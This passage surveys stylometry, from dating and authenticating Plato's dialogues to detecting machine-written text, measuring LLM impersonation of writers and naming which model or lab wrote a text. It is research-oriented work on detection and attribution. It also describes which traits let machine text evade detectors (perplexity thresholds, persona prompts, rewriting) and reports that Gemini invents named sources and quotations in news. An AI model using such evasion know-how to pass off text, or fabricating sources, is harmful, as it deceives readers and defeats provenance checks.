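The *Second Alcibiades* shows the opposite failure, in which a test misses a work that is probably not Plato's. One ancient writer credited the dialogue to Xenophon, and modern scholars mostly date it after Plato's death. One small clue is the spelling *outhen* for *ouden* ("nothing"), which points to the Hellenistic period. Ledger, using letter counts, found no sufficient reason to reject the dialogue. Alieva explains that a method based on very common features can miss a rare form that a philologist would notice at once.

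Ritter saw in 1888 that a close stylistic match can't prove a text genuine. He tried to detect forgeries by looking for works that mixed features from different periods or combined "early" content with "late" style. Several pieces that everybody rejects as spurious, including the *Sisyphus* and *On Virtue*, passed this test. He thought slightly more careful imitators would have escaped suspicion altogether. Brandwood drew a different lesson from the *Seventh Letter*. He found it incredible that a forger who blundered over Plato's ideas could have reproduced even his unconscious habits. That is a fair argument against an incompetent forger, but a weaker one against a pupil who had spent years reading and hearing Plato.

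Some of these works may be only partly Plato's. Alieva (2024), in *Новая количественная модель Платоновского корпуса 1*, takes up Thesleff's comparison with geology, in which layers of varying authenticity built up around a core that Plato wrote himself. A member of Plato's school might have finished one of his drafts or expanded a sketch. Verification software would have to classify such a text as either Plato's or not, and either result would be partly wrong.

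### What the method needs

Lutosławski remarked in 1897 that style statistics "require great numbers", and the feature being counted must itself occur many times. The *Apology* is long but mostly one man speaking, so it contains few replies. The formula that separated Keyser's three groups makes up 10 ± 10% of those replies, which is compatible with all three groups. For the short *Crito* the figure is 10 ± 7%, which is hardly better. For Delta, Kovalev recommends texts of more than 5,000 words, all in the same genre, and even then treats the result as a hypothesis for historians to confirm.

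Dating also requires some dialogues, preferably more than two, whose order is known from evidence other than stylistic counts. A straight line fits any two points, so the *Republic* and the *Laws* alone can't show whether Plato's style changed steadily between them. Ledger tried to solve this by assuming the order of further dialogues. One of his starting sets placed thirteen dialogues before the *Laws*, *Philebus*, *Statesman* and *Sophist*, and the resulting formula put those four late, as he had assumed. Different starting sets and different numbers of variables gave him 36 sequences, and Nails observes that his final order matches none of them exactly.

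Testing whether Plato wrote a dialogue requires writing known to be by the other candidates as well as writing known to be by Plato. Ledger admitted that if a competent but unknown imitator wrote the *Greater Hippias* and left nothing else, the counts would still make Plato the most likely author.

Those samples must also belong to the same genre. By Ledger's counts, Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, which consists largely of conversations with Socrates, was more like Plato than like Xenophon's own *Oeconomicus*. Keyser attributed this to genre. Ledger had labelled every sample by genre but never analysed each genre separately.

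## Telling machine-written prose from human prose

Researchers who study machine-written prose can easily test their methods on texts of known origin, which Plato scholars rarely did. They know the source of any text they generate with a model, and text published before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is very probably human, so they can count a detector's errors. More recent writing is harder to certify as human because the writer may have used a model without saying so.

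A detector can count features of style, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, or use a neural network to classify the text as a whole. Counting features is stylometry, as in the work on Plato. The other two methods also respond to how a text is written, but they don't count a writer's habits.

### Counting features of style

A feature-counting detector turns each text into a fixed list of numbers and passes it to a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell human and machine-written text apart by these numbers. Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025) built a typical one in *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*. Their software splits the text into words and sentences, labels the parts of speech, and computes 68 numbers, such as average sentence length, the share of nouns and the variety of the vocabulary.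 It then standardises these numbers, much as Delta does with word frequencies. A small neural network uses them to give the text a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as machine-written. The detector was 97% accurate on 1,997 essays kept out of the training data, half of them written by humans.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used only 14 features and a simpler classifier, whose arithmetic is easy to follow. It multiplies each standardised feature xᵢ by a learned weight βᵢ, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

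score = σ(β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Suppose there are two features, each with a weight of 0.8, and the constant is −1.2. A text one standard deviation above average on the first feature and two above on the second has a total of 0.8 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 1.2 and a score of 0.77. A text that is average on both features has a total of −1.2 and a score of 0.23.

Shan and colleagues compared about 5,000 human texts with about 40,000 from eight models, covering encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and stories. Accuracy in telling the two apart was above 90% for each kind of text and for every model except OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, where it was 79%.

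Lexical diversity and entropy were the most useful features for telling machine texts from human ones. Lexical diversity, the variety of a text's vocabulary, averaged two standard deviations higher in machine texts. Entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the words it contains, averaged one standard deviation higher. The researchers ran 14 tests: one on all the texts, one for each kind of text and one for each model. Lexical diversity was among the five most useful features in 13 of them and entropy in 12. Most of the other features helped only with some models or kinds of text.

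Counting can work on short samples. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, took roughly the first ten sentences, or 240 tokens, of 2,424 Wikipedia articles. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, to describe the same subjects in ten sentences. Their classifier combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. No subject appeared in both the training and the test data.

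The classifier separated Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 94% accuracy when it used 196 ready-made measures of grammar and vocabulary. Accuracy rose to 98% when it used 3,000 frequencies of words, parts of speech and short sequences of these, and was at least 99% for the other five models. A harder test, in which the classifier had to choose between Wikipedia and all six models, gives a rough idea of the false positive rate. It attributed about 2% of the human texts to a model when it used the 3,000 frequencies, and about 10% when it used the 196 measures.

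GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite", while the Wikipedia texts contained more dates and proper names. GPT-4's grammar also varied less from text to text, though this is partly because many different people wrote the Wikipedia articles. Other clues were artifacts of the experiment. LLaMA 2, for example, left double spaces between words, and the researchers removed 83 features involving spaces before comparing human and machine texts.

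These clues did not carry over well to new material. When Przystalski and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the training data, the classifier caught 88% of GPT-4's texts, down from 99%. They also entered their method in an existing benchmark that trains detectors on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and tests them on reviews and news. Its F1 score was 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the best entry and 0.66 for a simple baseline. Dates and proper names may help identify a human-written encyclopedia entry but aren't much use for judging a product review.

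Genre matters partly because it changes several features together. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) explains that a machine text with fewer past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns than a human one is probably just less narrative. A classifier trained on such texts could mistake a human instruction manual for machine writing. Classifiers can be very accurate within a single genre. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a Japanese study that, in some settings, separated human texts from those of seven models without error, using function words, pairs of parts of speech and phrase patterns.

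Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, tried to keep genre and plot the same across human and machine texts. They started with 744 samples, each 15,000 to 20,000 characters long, of twentieth-century French-language fiction by 22 authors. Five models summarised the samples in 500 words, then wrote 3,255 new stories from the summaries in the style of the original authors. A program represented each text by its frequencies of common words and gave it the majority label of its five nearest neighbours.

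With the 100 most common words, 96.85% of the labels were right, compared with the 81% a program would have scored by always answering "machine". About 126 labels were wrong, and Pawłowski and Walkowiak don't report how many of those were for human texts. If all of them were, the false positive rate would be 17%. The human samples may also have been unusually easy to label, because each novel supplied about ten of them and a sample's nearest neighbours could come from the same book. Accuracy fell with longer word lists, to 89% at 5,000 words, probably because rarer words reflect the plot, which each original shares with its imitations.

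Some of the machine-written stories also came out too short, so the researchers used a second prompt to ask for longer ones. That prompt changed the style enough to split every model's output into two groups, which no difference in author, genre or date could explain.

Delta can group texts in a similar way without training. In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan (2025) applied Burrows's Delta to stories of 150 to 500 words that crowd workers and three models wrote about someone falling in love with an artificial human. Each model's stories clustered tightly, while the human stories spread widely and a few by GPT-3.5 fell among them. O'Sullivan reports no error rates. Such a contrast is to be expected when each machine cluster has one source and the human stories have many. In the French study, samples by one human author were closer together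 than a model's imitations of that author.

Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya compared counts of trigrams, sequences of three words, with counts of single words. Russian trigrams include connecting phrases such as *o tom, chto* ("about the fact that"), which models seem to reproduce less consistently than people do. They pooled diary entries into eleven samples of 6,000 tokens, three human and eight machine-written, and scored each method by how well its clusters matched the true groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Cosine Delta scored 0.70 with trigrams and 0.12 with single words, while Burrows's Delta scored 0.53 with single words. A neural classifier they trained for comparison scored 0.28.

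There are only eleven samples, so moving one of them can change these scores considerably. The scores also don't show that trigrams could identify the source of a single diary entry, which would contain very few repeated phrases.

### Measuring predictability

A language model can score an existing text as well as write a new one. The detector runs the passage through a scoring model, which gives a probability for each token that actually comes next. It then combines these probabilities into a number called perplexity:

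perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as for a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens. Machine-written text usually has a low perplexity, because the software that writes it mostly picks probable tokens and different models tend to agree on which tokens are probable.

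Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, describe two detectors that use such probabilities. GPTZero, a commercial detector that began as a student project, combined perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. People tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones. (Other researchers use "burstiness" for variation in sentence length or for how unevenly words are distributed, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

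DetectGPT tests whether a particular model wrote a passage. A second program makes several slightly altered copies, for instance by swapping in synonyms, and the suspected model scores the original and the copies. The result is

D = ln p(original) − average of ln p(altered copies)

If a machine-written original scores −200 and its copies average −215, D is 15. For a human passage, the figures might be −260 and −263, so D is only 3. A model's own wording tends to be close to the most probable wording, so almost any change makes it less probable. Changes to human wording make less difference on average.

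Perplexity, unlike the counts used on Plato, depends on the scoring model as well as the text. A famous speech that occurs many times in the scoring model's training data will look predictable, whoever wrote it. Two scoring models can also give the same passage quite different perplexities.

A detector of this kind may also fail on text from a model that writes differently. Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, fills them all in at once, blanks out the tokens it gave the lowest probabilities, and repeats. Tarım and Onan compared a diffusion model, LLaDA, with an ordinary one, LLaMA, on 500 scientific abstracts. Each model rephrased the original abstracts and wrote new ones from the titles alone. Tarım and Onan used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity scores.

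| Text | Perplexity | Variation in sentence length | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 43.0 | 0.334 | 0.770 |
| LLaMA, rephrasing | 18.4 | 0.244 | 0.745 |
| LLaDA, rephrasing | 44.6 | 0.251 | 0.834 |
| LLaMA, from title | 25.3 | 0.307 | 0.883 |
| LLaDA, from title | 17.3 | 0.184 | 0.755 |

A perplexity threshold of 30 would catch the typical LLaMA rephrasing and miss the typical LLaDA one. But LLaDA also kept more of the original wording, so some of its human-like perplexity probably comes from words that people wrote. When the models wrote from titles, LLaDA's text was more predictable than LLaMA's, and its sentence lengths were further from the human figure. Tarım and Onan still call LLaDA "doubly stealthy" in this task, which contradicts their measurements. They didn't run any detectors on the texts, so the experiment shows which measures might fail but not how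 often a real detection product would fail.

The last column shows a problem for counted features too. Lexical diversity was above the human average in two of the machine sets and below it in the other two. A classifier that learned to treat varied vocabulary as a sign of machine writing, as Shan and colleagues' classifier did, would tend to misclassify text from the two sets with lower diversity.

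### Judging whole texts

The most accurate detectors today take the words themselves as input, instead of a list of features that people chose in advance. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network trained on many texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It is difficult to work out afterwards which clues the network uses.

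A general-purpose language model can do the same job if asked. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time, with no web access, tools or sample texts. They asked each model to list its observations, with a quotation for each and a note of whether it pointed to a human or a machine, and how strongly. The model then had to write an argument weighing the evidence and estimate the share of the prose that came from a machine, from 0 to 1. A text counted as machine-written at 0.5 or above. They also asked who had thought of the ideas, which is a separate question from who wrote the prose.

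Some observations in the answers are about style, such as a habit of hedging every claim. Others are about content, and it isn't always clear that these affected the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed for each of three leading models, including Opus 5.5. This was no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

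Prompting used to work badly. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose, and GPT-5.2, from 2025, was 75% accurate. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. These averages include mixed cases, in which people and models shared the work. For prose that was entirely human or entirely machine-made, the error rates in the sample were:

| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate |
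|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.4% | 10.5% |

The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The choice of model matters, since with the same prompt Fable 5.2 flagged no human texts as machine-written, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged about one in seven.

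Desai and colleagues tested some of the detectors on a much larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, including essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic papers. The documents averaged 751 words. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Even a detector that makes no errors on that many human texts could have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%, so the test can't show which of the two is better.

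One of the paper's twelve authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, and another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The human texts were also cleaner than those a detector would process in practice. They were all in English, and the researchers left out web pages that seemed to include machine-written summaries or machine translation. Leaving out those pages makes sense for measuring false positives, because a flag on one might be correct, but these choices mean the 0.01% rate does not apply to other languages or to messy web text.

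Because the benchmarks are public, the models' training data might include some of the texts. Desai and colleagues therefore also collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. Pangram labelled 812 of them human, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of those, or about four articles, as machine-written. Other leading models flagged up to 5%.

Nobody knows how many of these flags were mistakes, because the researchers could not check who had written the articles. Some may have come from newer models whose style the detectors didn't recognise. The percentages measure how often the other models flagged articles that Pangram had labelled human. If Pangram mislabelled a machine-written article as human, a correct flag from Gemini would count as a false positive, and if Gemini also missed it, the error would not appear at all. The actual false positive rate on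 fresh news could be lower or higher than 0.5%.

Within a single genre, some feature-counting studies did about as well as Pangram and the best prompted models, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because those studies used other texts and mostly older models. But Pangram and the best prompted models kept their error rates low across many genres at once, where counted features had the most trouble.

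### Imitating a particular writer

Someone who asks a model to write like a particular person may want the text to pass as that person's work or only as human work, and a text can succeed at either one without the other.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models imitate 400 ordinary writers of news, email, forum posts and blogs. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text. A verification program then compared the imitation with the real text. It accepted at least 95% of the imitated emails as the same person's writing, and about the same share of the news articles, but only 50% to 66% of the forum posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts.

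The high acceptance rates are weak evidence that the models imitated style. When the models received only the summary, and no samples of the person's writing, the verification program still accepted 93% to 94% of the news articles and about 85% of the emails, probably in large part because the imitation and the real text covered the same subject. Adding samples raised the rate by about ten percentage points for emails and for blogs, but increasing their number from two to ten made little difference.

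Most of the imitations did not pass as human when tested with GPTZero. It labelled at least 99% of the real texts human, but only 17% of GPT-4o's imitated emails and less than 1% of its other imitations. Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations passed more often, with 54% of its emails and about 20% of its other texts labelled human. So a verification program could accept an imitated email as one person's work while GPTZero labelled it machine-written.

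Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, removed the advantage of a shared subject by having GPT-4o rewrite a fixed text by an unrelated person in the style of each target. They used one such text for each of three genres (emails, text messages and tweets). They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a detailed checklist of features, and tested the imitations against six verification methods of the kind that forensic linguists use. The imitations did not evade these methods, and some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to the imitations' higher lexical diversity and entropy. Shan and colleagues found the same two features in machine text generally, and here the features persisted when the prompt asked for another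 person's style.

Newer models have improved only a little by this measure. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. It measured the distance between texts with a neural network trained to recognise authors. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation succeeded if it came within 0.26 of the real review, which most models struggled to achieve. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the sample, far more than people repeat themselves. The reviewers whose own texts were most alike were the easiest to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara chose all 100 for their consistent style, so most people would probably be harder to imitate.

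All of these imitations came from simple prompts. Gupta and Ishihara mention a 2025 study in which more elaborate attacks fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. Further training on a writer's own work, known as fine-tuning, can also improve imitations. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya fine-tuned a small model on the diaries of the Russian writer Mikhail Prishvin, and Burrows's Delta failed to distinguish its output from the real diaries. Trigrams did distinguish them, and any reader could too, because much of the output was nonsense.

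## Naming the model that wrote a text

After a detector labels a passage machine-written, someone may want to know which model wrote it. An investigator might need to trace harmful text to a provider, or a lab might suspect a competitor of training on its model's answers. This is the same kind of attribution problem as the *Federalist Papers*, except that the candidate authors can write thousands of new samples on request. With that many samples, researchers can tell a handful of known models apart almost perfectly. Accuracy drops when a text comes from a newer version of a model than those in the training data, or from a lab whose models were left out, and both are very common outside experiments.

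### Choosing from a list of known models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. The classifier uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. A final layer converts those numbers into a score for each of the five models, and the classifier picks the model with the highest score. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, whereas random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

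Chat models open their answers in set ways, such as "Certainly!" or "Based on the text provided", and the classifier named the right model about half the time from the first token alone. The rest of the answer also contains clues. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer into random order, accuracy barely fell. Shuffling destroys the grammar and the argument but keeps the word counts, so much of the signal must come from word choice alone. Delta also relies on word counts, but only those of the most common words.

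Instructions about length and formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy modestly. In a second group of four smaller open-weight models, it was 96.3% accurate on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the prompt limited answers to 100 words, and 91.4% when the prompt banned lists, bold type and other formatting. Much of the identifying signal also remained after another model rewrote the answers.

Models from the same family were much harder to separate. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one for 59.8% of answers, compared with 25% by chance. When it had to choose between two neighbouring sizes, it was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These models share most of their training, so their writing styles are probably similar.

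A wrong attribution can be worse than none, for example if a company uses it to accuse a competitor. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), who work at Copyleaks, which sells AI detection, therefore built a system that can decline to answer, described in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. They trained three classifiers of different designs on separate random samples of text from four model families (Claude, Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's models) and accepted an answer only when all three agreed. The classifiers disagreed on 1.06% of 200,000 test texts and were right on 99.88% of the rest.

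Voting reduces errors when the classifiers make different mistakes. Separately, the three classifiers were wrong on about 1.6%, 0.6% and 2.4% of the texts, and they agreed on the wrong family for 234 texts. If their errors were independent, all three would be expected to be wrong together on less than one text in the whole collection. The vote still helped a great deal, since the best single classifier made 1,294 errors, but a unanimous answer is much weaker evidence than three independent classifications would be.

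Bitton and colleagues then tested the system on texts by four models that were not among the candidates, so the only correct result was no agreement. The system gave no answer for 99.3% of texts by Microsoft's phi-4 and for all of those by Grok-1. For Mixtral, a model from the French lab Mistral, it gave no answer for only 65% and attributed most of the rest to OpenAI. It did worst on DeepSeek-R1, attributing 74.2% of the texts to OpenAI by unanimous vote. The 99.88% therefore applies only to texts by the four families, and users can rely on it only if they already know that a text comes from one of them.

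*Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that combines 140 measurements of style with a neural network. Six are simple measurements such as sentence length and the share of nouns, and 128 record which words depend grammatically on which others. The last six measure how much the text changes when another model rewrites it. The idea is that machine wording changes less than human wording. The neural network processes the whole text, and a final layer learns how to combine its output with the style measurements.

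Lu and colleagues' classifier assigned each text to one of six models or to a human author. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.945 to 0.966 on three collections of texts. The best earlier method scored between 0.939 and 0.949 and was slightly ahead on student essays, so the gain from adding counted features was small. A change of genre had a much larger effect. When the classifier was trained on news and tested on essays, its F1 fell from 0.966 to 0.708, which was still the best result among the methods they compared. They did not test it on texts by models other than those six.

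They also told four newer models to rewrite news articles in the same persona, to see whether that would hide their differences. The classifier's F1 was 0.952, about the same as without the persona, but a high score was easier to get because this test had fewer candidates than the main one. The result still suggests that asking a model for a different voice does little to hide which model wrote the text, at least when the classifier has samples from every candidate.

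### ATLAS, step by step

The classifiers above learn whatever separates the candidates in the training texts. Some of those differences may be specific to a subject or to one version of a model, and disappear when either changes. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Who's Behind the Text?* with ATLAS, a method that learns how each model family writes without being trained to tell families apart.

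ATLAS starts with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and leaves its weights unchanged. It adds a small set of trainable weights for each candidate family, and some that all the families share. Together, the added weights amount to a third of one percent of the model. Training adjusts the set for GPT only on texts by GPT, the set for Claude only on texts by Claude, and so on, to improve prediction of the next token. This produces several slightly different versions of Qwen, each best at predicting one family's writing.

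To attribute a new text, ATLAS runs it through every version and records the probability that each one gives to each token. The simplest rule would be to choose the family whose version gives the whole text the highest probability. But one very unusual token can then outweigh all the others. So ATLAS compares the families token by token and limits what each comparison can contribute. The score of family k on one token is

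rₖ = product, over every rival family j, of min(pₖ / pⱼ, 1)

where pₖ is the probability of the token under family k. A family scores 1 on a token if no rival predicts it better, and less than 1 if a rival does. It can't score more than 1, however large its lead. The scores are then averaged over all the tokens, and the family with the highest average wins.

Here is an invented example with two families and five tokens:

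| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first four | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.0000026 for A and 0.00001 for B, so the simple rule would choose B because of one token. The capped scores choose A, which predicts the other four tokens better. (The full method also takes the square root, fourth root and eighth root of each score, which makes large gaps count for less, and averages the four sets of results. In this example that gives 0.83 for A and 0.66 for B.)

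### New subjects and later versions

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on their own benchmark, MAABench, which contains texts of about 90 to 220 words by five model families, GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. All five wrote from the same prompts, so differences in subject couldn't reveal which family wrote a text. The training texts were news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, and came from a single version of each family.

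The next two tests each changed one condition. The first used patent abstracts and forum questions, with a prompt that assigned the model a persona. The second kept the original kinds of writing but used three later versions from each model family, such as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 in place of GPT-5. A final test made both changes. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt Sun and colleagues' classifier and trained it on the same texts.

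| Test texts | ATLAS | Sun and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New subjects | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Later versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New subjects and later versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The two methods perform almost equally in familiar conditions but differ on later versions of the models. ATLAS still loses 15 points on later versions, compared with less than 2 on new subjects, so these model families' styles changed more from one release to the next than from news to patents. Accuracy also fell more the further the tested version was from the one used in training.

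A single predictability score of the kind used to tell machine text from human text did much worse. Classifying texts by either of two such scores gave the right family only 44% to 46% of the time, even in familiar conditions. Text from all five families tends to be predictable, so a single score does little to distinguish them.

Capping each token's score explains only part of ATLAS's advantage. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training texts per family, ATLAS was right on 78.2% of later-version texts with plain averaging and 82.8% with capped scores. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 66.0% with the same amount of training data. About 12 points of ATLAS's 17-point lead therefore came from modelling each family's writing, and about 5 came from the cap. With only 1,000 training texts per family, ATLAS did better on later versions than any rival method did with 30,000.

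On an older benchmark of seven small open-weight models, ATLAS named the right model 95.7% of the time when trained on news and tested on essays, compared with 62.2% for the next best method. On the same benchmark, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89.7% when the test texts came from the seven models at higher temperatures. This drop contrasts with Sun and colleagues' finding that a classifier could hardly tell which temperature a model was using, which suggests that temperature has little effect on style. ATLAS's accuracy fell to 41.9% on texts in which the models had revised and continued human writing.

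ATLAS's errors on MAABench were also skewed towards Claude. On later versions, it attributed 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's to Claude. With new subjects as well, these shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. It still recognised over 92% of Claude's own texts. Each family supplied the same number of texts, so in this hardest test ATLAS wrongly attributed about 77 texts by Gemini or GPT to Claude for every 100 that Claude wrote. No more than about 57% of its "Claude" answers were therefore right.

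The choice of versions may partly explain this. The Claude model in the training data, Opus 4.6, came out in 2026, while the GPT and Gemini models came out in 2025, so Claude's style had less time to change before the tested versions appeared. If all the labs' styles were moving in a similar direction, newer Gemini text might also resemble a recent Claude more than an old Gemini.

### Naming the lab without a list

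ATLAS always chooses one of the families it was trained on. Desai and colleagues instead tested whether models could identify a text's source without a list to choose from. They collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces that 34 models from 11 labs had written from the same 75 prompts. They then asked five leading models to name the model that wrote each text, again without any samples, and scored the answers by lab, family and version.

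| Model used as detector | Right lab: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right lab: texts from the other eight labs | Right lab: all texts | Right family: all texts | Right version: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
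| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 named the wrong lab for only two of the 973 texts from the three big labs. This is a strong result for a method with no training on labelled examples, though these texts were mostly several times longer than MAABench's. Fable 5.2 was less reliable at naming the version, and its success depended heavily on how long the model had been public.

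A model that is good at spotting machine text isn't necessarily good at naming its source. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at telling machine prose from human prose, but when asked to name the source, it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for 93% of all texts, whoever had written them. The best detectors were also no better with their own lab's writing. Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, made both of its errors on texts by Claude.

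Results for the smaller labs varied widely around their 35.1% average. Fable 5.2 recognised 92% of the texts by Mistral's one model in the test, 57% of those from Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind Kimi, and about half of Alibaba's. It recognised only 5% from Elon Musk's xAI and 2% from the Chinese lab MiniMax. One likely reason for the low average is that far more text by the big labs' models circulates online, where it can end up in a detector's training data.

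On opinion pieces in seven languages other than English, including Bulgarian and Japanese, Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.2% of texts by the big three labs and 15.8% of texts by other labs. Its results on English opinion pieces were similar.

As with ATLAS, a high rate of recognising a lab's texts can hide a high rate of wrongly naming that lab. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" 587 times and was right 297 times. It answered "OpenAI" 776 times and was right 300 times. When it named one of the smaller labs, it was right 79% of the time.

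These percentages depend on the mixture of texts. The smaller labs supplied 21 of the 34 models in this test, and most people probably see a larger share of text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI than the test included. Suppose those three each produced 30% of the texts someone checks and the smaller labs together produced 10%. If Fable 5.2 made errors at the same rates as in the test, about 94% of its "Anthropic" answers would be right. For most collections of text, nobody knows the real mixture or, therefore, how reliable such an answer is.

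The strongest models can often name well-known human authors too, with nearly the same prompt. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of all 34 newly published stories by people with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads.

### What distinguishes each lab's style

The models again had to list their evidence. Desai and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to group this evidence by meaning and picked out the items that a detector cited much more often for one lab than for any other. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon described the three big labs' writing in largely the same way.

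By their account, GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, and often uses aphorisms. It omits the comma before "and" in a list, and its stories contain one-line paragraphs. Claude treats opposing views charitably, uses dry humor, and ends quietly. It puts spaces around its dashes and joins clauses with repeated "and". Gemini uses many adjectives and stock phrases, mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and in news articles invents named sources and their quotations.

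Several of these traits depend on the genre as well as the lab. The detectors cited Claude's repeated "and" mostly in stories, and Gemini's invented sources only in news, so checking an opinion piece for invented quotations would be the wrong test. An editor can also change the punctuation marks in seconds, and many programs convert quotation marks automatically.

As with the human-or-machine verdicts, the detectors may not have based their answers on the traits they listed. The traits themselves are probably real, since three models from two labs agreed on them. The traits that GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash listed were so general that they hardly distinguished one lab from another.

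Such profiles also go out of date. Sun and colleagues asked language models to describe the five chat models of 2024. In those descriptions, ChatGPT gave detailed explanations, while Claude's were shorter and more direct. Neither trait is prominent in the 2026 profiles, though some of the difference may come from comparing chat answers with stories and articles.

### Models trained on other models' text

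Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs use it because a strong model's answers are good training material and cheap to collect. The student can pick up the teacher's style along with its abilities, so someone trying to identify the source of the student's text may name the teacher's lab instead of the student's.

Ko and colleagues tested this on six student models whose makers had named the teacher. They trained ATLAS on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini only, then had it attribute each student's texts to one of the three. For every student, ATLAS attributed most of the texts to the real teacher, with shares from 63.3% to 93.6%. Two of GPT's students were built on different base models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, and ATLAS still attributed most of each one's texts to GPT. A student's style can therefore depend more on its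 teacher than on its base model.

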